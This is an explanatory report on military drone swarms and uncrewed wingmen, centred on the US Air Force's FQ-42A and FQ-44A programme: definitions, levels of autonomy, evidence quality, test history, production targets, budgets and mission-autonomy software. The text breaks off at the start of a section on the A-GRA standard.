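# Drone swarms and uncrewed wingmen: how mature they are and when the great powers expect to deploy them

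## What counts as a swarm, a wingman and a deployed weapon

In military use, a drone swarm is a group of drones whose software lets them share information and adjust to one another, so that one person can direct the group without flying each drone. An uncrewed wingman, or loyal wingman, is a jet-powered drone that uses software to fly with piloted aircraft and takes direction from them. The United States, China and Russia are building both. Officials, companies and reporters use these terms loosely. "Swarm" may refer to a light display over a stadium, and "deployed" can mean anything from a drone appearing at an exercise to a squadron ready for war.

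### Swarms and their lookalikes

Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* describes the basis of swarm logic as a computer model of a flock, in which each simulated bird follows three rules: stay close to the others, avoid hitting them, and fly at about their speed. A military swarm adds tasks, such as dividing a search area or sharing out targets. One computer, on the ground or aboard a lead drone, can work out every drone's moves and transmit them. Alternatively, the drones can exchange what they sense and each compute its own moves, so that losing any one drone doesn't stop the group.

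Specialists disagree about what counts as a swarm. *Drone Swarm Technologies* (2023), from the US Congress's audit office, GAO, sets the minimum at three drones and includes groups that follow flight paths fixed before take-off. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, from the London defence institute RUSI, reserves the word for collectively intelligent drones that react to new situations by themselves, and calls most of today's systems "single operator, multi-platform". The definition above falls between the two because it requires the drones to adjust to one another but not to operate without a person.

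A practical test of whether a group of drones is a swarm is whether another drone takes over the work of one that drops out. In a light show, a lost drone leaves a hole in the picture because each drone flies a routine that engineers wrote beforehand. The distinction matters particularly for China because, as RUSI notes, some visions of Chinese drone clouds descending on Taiwan draw on light shows.

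A mass launch fails the same test because its drones do not coordinate in flight, though people often call it a swarm because of the numbers. Most large salvos use one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves on their targets. According to *Defining Autonomy* (2026) from CSIS, a Washington research institute, Russia sent about 5,300 Iranian-designed Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in October 2025, nearly 24 for every cruise or ballistic missile. Larger numbers do not make up for the lack of coordination. RUSI cites evidence that Russian salvos of hundreds of drones are less efficient than smaller ones.

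Drones that each have their own pilot are even further from being a swarm. According to CSIS, a Ukrainian or Russian strike with a single first-person-view drone, which its pilot steers through an onboard camera, takes three to six people: the pilot, someone watching the sensor and jamming feeds, an engineer for the payload and a commander who approves the attack. Several crews may plan a raid together and talk by radio throughout, but people do the coordinating, and adding drones means adding crews.

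In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases with 117 partly autonomous drones. RUSI's commentary describes the raid as "swarm-like", while *Scientific American* uses it as an example of what drones can do without communicating with one another. By this report's definition, the raid was a mass launch of drones with good software, not a swarm.

Mission autonomy is the software that decides how a drone carries out a task, as distinct from the software that keeps it flying. An orchestrator is software that turns one operator's orders into tasks for a mixed fleet of drones. The Pentagon offered up to $100 million for one in January 2026, and Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* quotes the general in charge asking for a system that lets commanders give orders in plain language instead of clicking through menus. An orchestrator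 does not by itself create a swarm, since one person could use it to send twenty drones on twenty separate tasks.

### What a wingman is for

The US military uses the name Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) for both its uncrewed wingmen and the programme that buys them. It buys them in increments, each with its own requirements, designs and purchases. The FQ-42A and FQ-44A belong to Increment 1. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, lists the missions the Air Force has in mind for them: air combat, ground strikes, electronic warfare, targeting and reconnaissance.

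A wingman carries missiles beyond the limited number a fighter can hold, and can launch them from a different direction. It can fly ahead with its sensors on and pass back what it detects, while the piloted aircraft stays further away and gives off fewer signals. It can jam enemy radars from closer in than a commander would want to send a person. It also gives the enemy more to shoot at. The January 2025 version of the Congressional Research Service's briefing quotes General Kenneth Wilsbach, then the Air Force's commander in the Pacific, who argued in 2023 that an opponent facing so many aircraft would have to wonder which ones were worth a missile.

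Air Force officials have estimated that a CCA might cost about a third as much as a piloted fighter, and they expect to save more by training largely in simulators, so that the aircraft fly less. Their early planning figure of 1,000 CCAs assumed two for each of 500 advanced fighters. Enthusiasts often call CCAs attritable, meaning cheap enough that commanders can accept losing them. That is debatable at a third of a fighter's price, and a commander with eight wingmen may be much less willing to lose one than a commander with eighty.

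Not every wingman is part of a swarm. A single drone that follows a pilot's orders is only a wingman. If a pilot gives four drones only an area to search and they divide the work among themselves, they are both wingmen and a small swarm.

### In, on and out of the loop

For both kinds of weapon, the most contested question is who chooses the target. Writers often describe a person as in, on or out of "the loop", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. These labels are informal, and CSIS pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that "human in the loop" appears nowhere in Pentagon policy. The official categories come from the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches them to the loop terms.

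A weapon with a person in the loop is semi-autonomous: it can fly and manoeuvre by itself, but a person chooses or approves its targets. The standard example is a fire-and-forget missile, where the pilot selects an enemy aircraft and launches, and the missile then homes in on it. The Pentagon also lets a semi-autonomous weapon's software find, track and rank possible targets and time the shot, provided an operator decides what to attack.

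With a person on the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets itself while an operator watches and can stop it. Air defences at a base can work this way when missiles arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot.

A weapon with the person out of the loop needs no human intervention once it is active. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that detects enemy radar emissions and attacks their source, arguably qualifies. So this kind of autonomy is decades old, at least against targets that emit radar signals.

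Swarms are hard to fit into these categories because an operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may approve a whole "specific target group" at once. Under the Pentagon's definition, this could be a particular flight of aircraft or formation of tanks, but not a general type of tank. Just Security describes a case in which a brigade sends a swarm against a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the original approval still covers a drone that searches for one of those tanks.

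An observer also cannot tell a drone's category from its hardware. Anduril, an American defence company, marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still made the final decision on each attack. The same aircraft could be supervised or semi-autonomous depending on its settings and its user's orders. Ukrainian intelligence says Russia's V2U attack drone can choose and strike targets by itself, but CSIS says that nobody has fielded full end-to-end autonomy and that Russia has come closest with the V2U. Later in the same paper, CSIS says Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Claims that a drone is autonomous therefore need caution, even when they come from careful sources.

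### The ladder of maturity

A programme can be described as "operational" or "flying" at very different stages. The ladder below separates them.

| Rung | What has happened | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prototype flight | A test aircraft has flown | Whether it can do a military task |
| 2. Flight with a piloted aircraft | The drone has flown beside a crewed aircraft and taken direction from it | Whether the link and the software survive jamming and surprise |
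| 3. Weapon release | The drone has fired or dropped a weapon in a test | Whether it could do so against an enemy who hides and shoots back |
| 4. Production contract | A government has ordered aircraft for its forces, beyond test models | When they will arrive, and how many |
| 5. Fielding | An ordinary unit has received the system for its own use | Whether the unit can fight with it |
| 6. Initial operational capability (IOC) | A first unit has the equipment, training and support to use the system in war | How large and how good the force is |
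| 7. Use in combat | Forces have used the system against an enemy | Whether it worked as described, and how often |

A swarm has no piloted aircraft to fly beside. Its second rung is a flight in which the drones coordinate under one person's direction.

Fielding and initial operational capability (IOC) are the hardest terms to pin down. A system is fielded when an ordinary military unit has received it for its own use, whether or not the unit is ready to fight with it. The Pentagon's directive similarly excludes tests, exercises and experiments from fielding. Prototypes held by an experimental unit therefore do not count, but a prototype that commanders use in operations does. IOC is a stricter standard. The DSCA, the Pentagon agency that handles arms sales to allies, defines it as the point when some of the units due to get a system have it and can both use and maintain it. The details vary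 by programme, and according to a Department of Defense glossary entry, each service defines the term slightly differently. Two IOC dates may therefore be based on different numbers of aircraft.

A program can reach the rungs out of order or skip some. A government may sign a production contract before the first weapon test to save time, and an army at war may send a prototype straight to the front, reaching the seventh rung without the fifth or sixth.

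An invented wingman, the Harrow, shows how this affects dates. In March 2028 test crews take four Harrows to an overseas base for a two-week exercise, and the defence minister announces that the Harrow "has deployed to the region". In September 2029 the first ordinary squadron receives twelve, and the manufacturer's press office reports that the Harrow "is deployed". But the squadron has few trained maintainers and no missiles cleared for use, so the air force does not declare IOC until June 2031, which the official history gives as the date the Harrow was "deployed". All three uses of the word are defensible, but the dates span more than three years. An analyst who compared the minister's 2028 date with a rival country's IOC of 2030 would conclude that the Harrow was two years ahead, when it was actually about a year behind.

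### How far to trust each kind of evidence

Public evidence about these programmes varies in strength according to who checked it and what a false statement would cost them.

Audits and budget documents rank highest as evidence. Auditors can demand internal records and have no product to promote, so they can establish late deliveries, rising costs and failed tests. Their reports go out of date quickly and omit classified results. Audit offices also publish work that isn't an audit, such as GAO's swarm paper, which GAO labels as not an audit product. Budget papers show what a government wants to buy and when, but legislators may approve a different amount. For research on CCAs in fiscal 2026, the Air Force asked for $111.4 million in ordinary annual funds, on top of $678 million that Congress had granted in a separate act. The House passed a bill with $494.9 million, the sum the Air Force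 had projected for that year in its previous budget, while the Senate's appropriations committee kept to the request. A "CCA budget" quoted from only one of these papers could therefore be off by a factor of four. China and Russia publish far less about individual weapons, so outsiders have to rely on weaker sources.

A signed contract is the next strongest evidence. It shows that a customer has committed to pay, and its terms show what for. In 2024, for example, the Air Force gave five companies initial CCA contracts and then chose two to build test aircraft, but neither step was an order for a fleet. A contract also doesn't show that anything has been delivered. An announced target is weaker evidence still. Replicator, the Pentagon's effort to buy thousands of small autonomous drones quickly, missed its August 2025 delivery goal.

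An observed test is one that independent evaluators, reporters or foreign officers watched. It shows that a system did a particular thing on a particular day, but gives little evidence of how the system would perform on other days. The useful details are the number of operators, whether anyone jammed the radios, and whether the drones responded to events or followed a script. According to Defense One, LOCUST, a US Navy swarm effort of the past decade, relied on choreographed manoeuvres. Spectators could easily have mistaken these for cooperation between the drones.

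Company releases are most reliable on simple, dated facts and least reliable on descriptions of what a product can do. When Anduril announced in October 2025 that its CCA prototype had flown, its customer could have contradicted a false claim. But contractors, as Just Security observes, tend to describe their products in whatever terms win the contract. Words like "autonomous" and "combat-ready" in a release should not be treated as evidence until someone outside the company supplies the details.

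Parades and state television rank last as evidence. A parade shows that a country has built an object of a certain shape and wants others to see it, but the object may be a mock-up, and viewers learn nothing about its software. Television footage can also show that an aircraft flies, but editors choose the shots, and viewers cannot tell how many attempts failed or whether the drones were coordinating.

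Combat reports do not fit neatly into this order. Wreckage examined by independent specialists can be excellent evidence that a weapon reached the front, but it is much weaker evidence of how the weapon chose its target. A 2021 United Nations report described Libyan government forces using the Turkish Kargu-2 drone against retreating fighters without a data link to an operator, and some analysts concluded that it had acted fully autonomously. The manufacturer, STM, disputes that and maintains that a person is meant to carry out the drone's precision strikes. A wrecked Kargu-2 would look much the same whether or not a person had chosen its target.

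## The US Air Force's first uncrewed fighters, the FQ-42A and FQ-44A

The CCA programme's first two aircraft are General Atomics' FQ-42A and Anduril's FQ-44A. General Atomics is the Californian company that makes the Reaper drone. F stands for fighter and Q for an uncrewed aircraft. Prototypes carry an extra Y, so most reports call the test aircraft the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A. General Atomics has named its aircraft Vengeance (earlier reports call it Dark Merlin), and Anduril's is called Fury. By the start of December 2026 each type had flown, fired a missile in a test and won a production contract, but the Air Force had fielded neither.

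### From selection to first flight

In April 2024 the Air Force narrowed Increment 1 from five companies to two. It kept General Atomics and Anduril and dropped Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, which built nearly all the fighters and bombers it flies today.

Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, traces the FQ-42A to one of a family of General Atomics drones that share a common core, and the FQ-44A to a drone that was meant to play the enemy in pilot training. Much about both designs remains secret, but one visible difference is that only the FQ-42A has an internal weapons bay. It can also carry missiles externally. The FQ-44A's missiles hang under its wings, where they reflect radar and make the aircraft easier to detect. Rogoway thinks the bay could become a strong selling point, because the Air Force expects CCAs to fly at the front of a battle.

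The YFQ-42A first flew on 27 August 2025, as Montalbano (2025) reported in *CCA prototype built by GA-ASI flies for the first time*, and the YFQ-44A followed in October. The YFQ-42A took sixteen months from selection to first flight, which is quick for a combat aircraft. However, a first flight shows only that the airframe, engine and flight controls work together.

Evidence for the second rung, flight with a piloted aircraft, is stronger for the FQ-44A. *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay* (D'Urso, 2026) reproduces a General Atomics photograph of an FQ-42 in formation with an F-35A and an F-15E. The photograph is good evidence that the three flew together, but not that either pilot was directing the drone. TWZ, the defence news site that Rogoway edits, has reported that an F-22 pilot controlled an FQ-44 from the cockpit, which is the simplest form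 of a wingman's basic job.

Test crews also had to prepare the aircraft to carry weapons. In February 2026 the Air Force released a picture of a YFQ-44A carrying an inert AIM-120, the standard American radar-guided missile for hitting aircraft beyond visual range. These tests are called captive carry because the missile stays attached throughout the flight. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, crews first measured how the aircraft handled with the missile aboard. They then tested the data link between aircraft and weapon, and checked in a simulated environment that the drone carried out an operator's commands precisely. The YFQ-42A went through similar trials, though later or less publicly. Trevithick (2026) noted in *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* that nobody outside the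 programme had seen the YFQ-42A carry a munition by mid-July.

### The crash of April 2026

On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after taking off from an airport that General Atomics owns in the California desert. The crash destroyed the aircraft but injured nobody. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes it to an autopilot miscalculation of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. An autopilot uses both values to work out how far to move the control surfaces. If it gets the centre of gravity wrong, it can push the nose too far up or down, and an aircraft that has just taken off has little height in which to recover.

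A fault in a new high-performance autopilot that General Atomics had designed for this prototype caused the crash, according to David Alexander, president of its aircraft business, in Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. An autopilot is separate from mission autonomy, so the crash is poor evidence about whether software can act as a wingman. It does show the company was flying the prototype before its flight software was sound.

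Flights stopped for about six weeks while the company and the Air Force jointly reviewed the accident and corrected the software, but ground tests continued. The YFQ-42A flew again on 20 May, according to Defense One (2026), a day before General Atomics announced the flight. The detailed public account of the cause comes from the manufacturer, which benefits if software can fix the fault. But the Air Force took part in the review and was weeks from deciding whether to buy the aircraft, so it had good reason to reject a convenient explanation.

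Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the Air Force's purchases of fighters and advanced aircraft, took the episode as support for his approach. He told reporters that the programme chooses to "accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk", according to Breaking Defense. The Air Force would rather push prototypes hard and lose one in California than keep its fighter units waiting for the aircraft or discover the fault in a war. But when it orders aircraft before testing ends, the makers must correct any fault found later in aircraft that have already left the factory. A new autopilot setting can reach a whole fleet quickly, but a cracked wing joint would take much longer and cost more to fix.

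### The Experimental Operations Unit

The Experimental Operations Unit is a squadron headquartered at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026), its job is to test CCAs and work out how they will fit into the rest of the Air Force. Test engineers establish whether an aircraft does what its makers promised, while the unit studies how a squadron would use one, including who launches it, who repairs it and how many people that takes.

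In April 2026 the unit worked with the YFQ-44A at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026) mentions hands-on testing over a series of sorties, and a photograph in Defense Daily's *YFQ-44A Fired AMRAAM In Recent Test In Mojave Desert* shows the unit's personnel and Anduril's staff during maintenance of the aircraft. Airmen were therefore handling the YFQ-44A about six months after its first flight. In February General Dale White, who oversees the programme, had said that airmen would start experimenting with CCAs in the summer.

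The sorties are modest evidence of readiness, because Anduril's staff were still present and no CCA had yet fired a missile. Nobody outside the programme can tell whether airmen could have kept the aircraft flying by themselves. A Fury has since gone to Creech Air Force Base, also in Nevada, for deployment trials, and Rogoway lists ground handling and control from the cockpit among the problems testers are now working on.

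### The production contracts

On 17 June 2026 the Air Force awarded General Atomics and Anduril contracts to finish developing their aircraft and begin production. It had invited all five original bidders to compete again but chose the same two, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. Helfrich said the April crash played no part in the decision. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* says the award came four months early and that both designs are ready for full-scale manufacturing.

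The Air Force's binding order may be for well under 150 aircraft, although Air & Space Forces Magazine describes the contracts as being for at least 150 between the two companies by the end of the decade. The contracts cover the first three lots, or production batches. Helfrich did not say how the lots would be divided, but he said the numbers would depend partly on how well each company delivered. In TWZ's *USAF Orders Both General Atomics’ FQ-42 And Anduril’s FQ-44 Into Production*, Anduril describes "an initial set" of aircraft for further testing and eventual fielding, plus a structure through which the Air Force can buy more lots over several years.

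Buying both types protects the Air Force if one design disappoints or one factory falls behind. According to TWZ, having two very different aircraft also gives commanders more options from the start. But the Air Force will need two sets of spare parts and two kinds of training for maintainers. It is separately buying the mission autonomy software that will direct the aircraft, and plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027, about a year after ordering the aircraft.

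The order came before either type had fired a missile, so both aircraft reached the fourth rung of the ladder before the third. Helfrich had defended taking this test risk.

### Two missile shots

The YFQ-44A was the first of the two to fire a missile. In a test that the Air Force announced on 15 July 2026, it took off from Edwards and launched an AIM-120 from under its wing over the Mojave Desert. Mark Shushnar, Anduril's vice-president for autonomous airpower, told Trevithick that the company's Lattice software received a target track (a running record of a target's position and movement), then an operator ordered the aircraft to attack, and it fired. Shushnar called this an "end-to-end, beyond-line-of-sight strike against a simulated target".

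A person therefore chose to attack, and the drone carried out the attack. The U.S. Air Force says that only a human operator can decide to release a weapon from a CCA. In the same announcement, White said that the aircraft could "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". Both statements can be true if the person picks the target and sets the limits while the software handles the steps up to launch, which would make the aircraft semi-autonomous in the Pentagon's sense. Neither the Air Force nor Anduril said in its announcement where the operator sat. This matters because a wingman is supposed to take orders from a pilot who is also flying a fighter, and giving orders while flying is much harder than giving one order from a desk.

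Accounts conflict on whether the missile was live. An Air Force spokesperson told Air Force Times that it was inert. D'Urso (2026), in *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time*, judged from a photograph that it was probably live, because it had a yellow band, which marks an explosive warhead, as well as a brown one, which marks fuel. The phrase "live fire" doesn't settle the question, since it can mean only that the missile left the aircraft under its own power. Testers often replace the warhead with instruments and keep the rocket motor. The spokesperson may have meant something like that, but then the yellow band is hard to explain.

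The missile's target was digital, existing only as data, and this matters more for judging the aircraft than the warhead does. General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force's chief of staff, told Breaking Defense (2026) that the missile had come off the aircraft and "was tracking the target", but declined to give more detail on security grounds. Presumably the missile steered by data from the test system, because its radar seeker would have had nothing solid to detect. The test was good evidence that the YFQ-44A can release a missile safely and that the chain from operator to drone to weapon works, but it gave no evidence that the drone can find an enemy with its own sensors or that its missile will hit an aircraft that is turning, jamming or shooting back.

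General Atomics followed in November with a test that the Air Force announced on the 30th. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026), the YFQ-42A operated from the Navy's China Lake weapons station in California and fired an AIM-120 from its internal bay, again at a digital target. D'Urso describes the missile as live. The rule that a person decides on every weapon release applies to the whole programme, so it covered this shot too.

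Launching a missile from an internal bay is harder than launching one from under a wing. The doors must open into fast-moving air, and the missile has to fall clear of the body before or as its motor lights. The aircraft also loses the missile's weight all at once, which shifts its centre of gravity. An aircraft of this type had crashed seven months earlier because its autopilot got the weight and centre of gravity wrong, so a clean release is some reassurance that the correction worked. A single release is limited evidence, however, and General Atomics declined to tell DefenseScoop what it had learned.

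Turkish and Australian drones had already fired missiles at physical targets, whereas the American missiles had none. Trevithick points out that in December 2025 a Turkish Kizilelma drone fired two missiles, one of them at a real target drone, and that later that month an Australian MQ-28, made by Boeing, successfully engaged a jet-powered target drone with an AIM-120. Neither test resembled combat, because target drones fly predictable paths and don't defend themselves.

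Both aircraft were due to take part in Emerald Flag, a December 2026 exercise that the Air Force is using to validate them and integrate them with the rest of its forces. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the service would release limited details afterwards and would not discuss test plans or desired outcomes in advance. Without knowing the desired outcomes, outsiders will find it hard to check any claim that the exercise succeeded.

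### From 100 aircraft to 500

The Air Force has raised its purchase targets twice since 2024, and the wording has changed along with the numbers.

| Date of statement | Number of CCAs | Deadline | What counts towards the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Over 100 | 2029 | Aircraft on order or delivered |
| June 2026 | Over 150 | End of the decade | Aircraft procured |
| September 2026 | At least 500 | 2032 | Aircraft in service |
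| June 2026 | About 1,000 | None | Aircraft fielded |

Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, gave the 2024 figure and also told Congress that the service might eventually buy 1,000 to 2,000. In March 2026 White said planners were reconsidering these numbers, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Revisiting Production Goals for CCA with Eye Toward ‘Scale’* reports. Troy Meink, the current secretary, gave the June and September figures.

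Meink's September target is larger than Kendall's and also stricter, because it excludes aircraft that are on order but still in the factory. The figure is easy to confuse with two others. Aviation Week's *USAF Secretary Lays Out Aggressive Goals For Autonomous Aircraft* gives a goal of 1,000 new autonomous aircraft by 2032, but only half of those are CCAs, and the other 500 are a cheaper type that will eventually replace the Reaper. The long-term fleet of about 1,000 CCAs is a separate goal without a date. Early plans called for two CCAs for each of 500 advanced fighters, so 500 CCAs would provide only one each.

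Going from 150 to 500 requires 350 more aircraft. The yearly output this needs depends on how one reads the deadlines:

- If the Air Force has 150 at the end of 2029 and 500 at the end of 2032, the two companies must deliver about 117 a year between them (350 divided by three).
- If "the end of the decade" means the end of 2030, they have two years and must deliver 175 a year.

Reaching 150 is much easier. It requires an average of about 43 aircraft a year from June 2026 to the end of 2029, but output would have to nearly triple afterwards. With the later deadline, the average falls to about 33 a year, and output would then have to grow more than fivefold. Both increases are probably underestimates, because the 150 need only be procured by the deadline, not delivered. If 50 were still on the production line at the end of 2029, the companies would have to deliver 400 in the next three years,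 or 133 a year. New squadrons also need time to train before the Air Force can reasonably call the aircraft in service.

For comparison, the Air Force asked to buy 38 F-35s and 24 F-15EXs in 2027, or 62 piloted fighters. To meet the 2032 target, it would have to receive CCAs at roughly twice that rate, or almost three times that rate with the later deadline.

Public statements don't settle whether the factories can build 117 or 175 aircraft a year, because none gives a yearly production figure. Anduril's plant in Ohio produced its first YFQ-44A on 27 July 2026 (Stassis, 2026, *First Anduril YFQ-44A rolls off production line for US CCA program*), and Meink said in September that aircraft had begun to leave both companies' lines. Shushnar told Air & Space Forces Magazine that Anduril had already used its full-rate tools and processes on the prototypes. Early aircraft are usually the slowest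 to build, so the first deliveries will be only weak evidence of the rate in 2031.

### What $996.5 million buys

The Air Force had spent almost $1.91 billion developing CCAs since fiscal 2024 before it first asked for money to buy them. For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, it requested $996.5 million for procurement, $150 million for advance procurement for 2028 and $1.37 billion for more research and development, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants Nearly $1 Billion to Start Buying CCAs in 2027*. The often-reported programme total of $2.37 billion excludes the advance procurement.

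The budget documents do not include the number of aircraft. Price estimates have ranged from $5 million to $30 million each, so the purchase money could cover very different fleets:

| Price of one aircraft | Whole aircraft that $996.5 million would buy |
|---|---|
| $30 million | 33 |
| $25 million | 39 |
| $15 million | 66 |
| $5 million | 199 |

The table's lowest price, $5 million, is implausible for Increment 1 because one year's funding would buy more aircraft than the Air Force planned in June to acquire by the end of the decade. A price of $25 million fits much better, since it would buy about 40 aircraft a year, close to the average of 43 that the plan for 150 requires. Officials' statements set only an upper limit. Helfrich has said that the aircraft costs at most a third as much as an F-35, which is roughly $30 million.

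Outsiders can only estimate the price and quantity of the aircraft. Helfrich told reporters in June that the cost is classified, and publishing the quantity would let anyone approximate the price by dividing the budget by it, so the Air Force has to withhold both. Procurement money also pays for initial spare parts. If spares took a tenth of the $996.5 million, the rest would buy 35 aircraft at $25 million each instead of 39. The two types of aircraft may also differ in price. Mission autonomy is under separate contracts, so an aircraft's price may not include the software it needs to operate as a wingman.

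Congress sets the final sum, which may differ from the request, as the gap between the House and Senate figures for fiscal 2026 suggests. On 1 December 2026, two months into fiscal 2027, DefenseScoop still described the $996.5 million as a request that would start procurement. At $25 million an aircraft, every $100 million that Congress cut from the 2027 request would mean four fewer CCAs for the Air Force.

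The request is also small beside the September target. Going from 150 to 500 aircraft at $25 million each would cost $8.75 billion, or about $2.9 billion a year over three years, nearly three times the 2027 procurement request. Even at $15 million each, the yearly cost would be $1.75 billion. The Air Force will also need money for the 500 Reaper successors it wants by the same date.

### Increment 2 and the wargames

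The Air Force originally planned for Increment 2 to be a stealthy, high-end aircraft, more advanced than those in Increment 1. It then found in wargames that large numbers of simpler CCAs would be more valuable in a Pacific war, so it reopened the concept, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's account of the production review.

With $3 billion, for example, the Air Force could buy 100 aircraft at $30 million each or 300 at $10 million each. The cheaper fleet can carry more missiles in total, even if each aircraft carries fewer, and it gives an enemy three times as many targets. Each aircraft is also closer to being cheap enough to lose in combat.

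The case for the expensive aircraft depends mainly on whether the cheap one can reach the fight. A cheaper drone may have less range, which in the Pacific could force it to take off from bases that Chinese missiles can strike. It may also be easier to detect and shoot down. If 250 of 300 simple aircraft are lost before they fire, 100 stealthy ones that mostly survive are the better purchase. Wargame designers have to assume such loss rates, and the Air Force has not published the assumptions behind these games. The games' result is a reason to look harder at cheap aircraft, but it does not prove that they would work.

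In late 2025 the Air Force gave nine companies preliminary contracts for Increment 2, but did not disclose their names or the sums. Firm requirements are not public either. Companies have proposed a range of designs, many of them cheap. The Air Force has designated Northrop Grumman's Talon Blue, a drone that first appeared in December 2025, the YFQ-48A. The designation does not mean the Air Force has ordered the drone, and TWZ does not firmly link it to Increment 2. The Marine Corps and Navy are pursuing their own CCAs.

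How many FQ-42As and FQ-44As the Air Force should buy depends partly on Increment 2. Discussing the production review in March 2026, White asked whether the Air Force should build more Increment 1 aircraft because of the gap in production before Increment 2. Larger orders would get more aircraft to squadrons sooner and keep both factories busy, but they would commit billions of dollars to designs the Air Force chose before its planners had settled what a CCA should cost. Rogoway thinks the target of at least 500 aircraft by 2032 covers only Increment 1. If that is right, the Air Force has chosen to expand production of its existing aircraft, and any cheaper design would be in addition to them.

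## The software that flies American wingmen

The Air Force ordered the FQ-42A and FQ-44A into production in June 2026 and signed separate contracts the same day for the software that will control what they do in the air. It had not yet settled whose software it would use.

### Three layers and one order

A wingman depends on three layers of software and equipment. Flight control keeps the aircraft stable and pointed the right way. Mission autonomy works out how to carry out a task. The link to the pilot, which includes the radios and the cockpit display, carries orders to the wingman and reports back to the pilot.

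Suppose an F-22 pilot wants an FQ-44A to hold a patrol line 40 miles ahead and report anything it detects. The design details are secret, but the order would pass through the layers roughly as follows.

The pilot first marks the line on a screen. In October 2025 an F-22 pilot directed an MQ-20, an older General Atomics jet drone that stands in for a wingman in tests. Australian Aviation's *US Air Force demonstrates manned-unmanned teaming capabilities* describes the pilot's display as essentially a tablet that works with the fighter's existing systems. L3Harris, an American electronics company, supplied the datalinks and radios. The order can be as short as two points on a map, a height and an instruction to report. It contains no steering commands, so a pilot flying alone in a fighter has time to send it.

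Mission autonomy then turns the order into a plan. It picks a route to the line, calculates how long the drone's fuel will last there, and chooses where to turn and which way to point the sensors. It also keeps revising the plan, for example by finding a new route if another aircraft blocks the first. If the radar detects something, the software decides whether the pilot would want to know. An ordinary autopilot could fly the line but could not make or revise the plan, or decide what to report.

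Flight control software receives headings, altitudes and speeds from the mission autonomy software and moves the control surfaces and throttle to match them. The YFQ-42A crash of April 2026 began in this layer. Once the drone is on course, any report goes back over the datalink to the pilot's screen.

Test crews have already tried a similar order in flight. In February 2026, an F-22 pilot told an MQ-20 to change its waypoints, fly a combat air patrol and carry out simulated attacks, according to The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026).

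Developers usually have to prove the lower layer first. Shield AI, an American company that sells mission autonomy, did this with the Navy on the BQM-177A, a jet normally used as a practice target. In August 2025 its software flew the jet to check the control laws and some basic behaviours. The software then flew two of the jets on a mission in December (Shield AI, 2026).

If an enemy jammed the datalink in the patrol example, the FQ-44A could keep flying its patrol, because the plan is already aboard, but it could not report back or receive permission to fire. Brandon Tseng, Shield AI's president, told TWZ in 2024 that the company's technology allows "mission execution, with no remote pilot, no communications, and no GPS". The U.S. Air Force promises that a human operator keeps command and control of a CCA at all times. Both statements can be true while the link works, but under heavy jamming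 the Air Force would have to choose between a drone that waits for orders and one that acts on orders it received earlier.

### Hivemind, Lattice and Sidekick

The three mission autonomy products with the best-documented roles in the CCA programme are Shield AI's Hivemind, Sidekick from Collins Aerospace (part of the defence group RTX), and Anduril's Lattice, which the company uses on its own aircraft.

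Shield AI sells Hivemind as software that can replace the pilot on many aircraft. It has flown the BQM-177A, a modified F-16 and the YFQ-44A. The company also sells it as a kit for other firms to build with. *Shield AI software cuts autonomous flight development to six weeks* (Terrill, 2026) reports Shield AI's claim that Honeywell Aerospace reached autonomous flight with Hivemind in six weeks instead of 54 weeks. That claim covers only the time to a first autonomous flight, which is far less demanding than a combat mission.

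Anduril used its own software for the YFQ-44A's early flights. Before the first one, Anduril vice-president Diem Salmon said the aircraft had "no stick and throttle" (Losey 2025, *Anduril nears first drone wingman flight, promises early autonomy*). A person on the ground would press a button, and the aircraft would taxi, take off, fly a planned route and land under human supervision. General Atomics began with a remote pilot, as it does with all its new aircraft, because it considers that safer and gets better data that way. Anduril's method moved some of the software testing earlier. But a preplanned flight requires few of the decisions that mission autonomy software is meant to make, so the first flight was better evidence about flight control than about Lattice's ability to act as a wingman. The missile test of July 2026, in which Lattice carried out an operator's order to attack, is stronger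 evidence of that ability.

### A-GRA and the trials of February 2026

The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA) is a government-owned standard for connecting mission autonomy software to an aircraft. It is meant to prevent vendor lock, in which a customer cannot change software suppliers without going back to the aircraft's maker.

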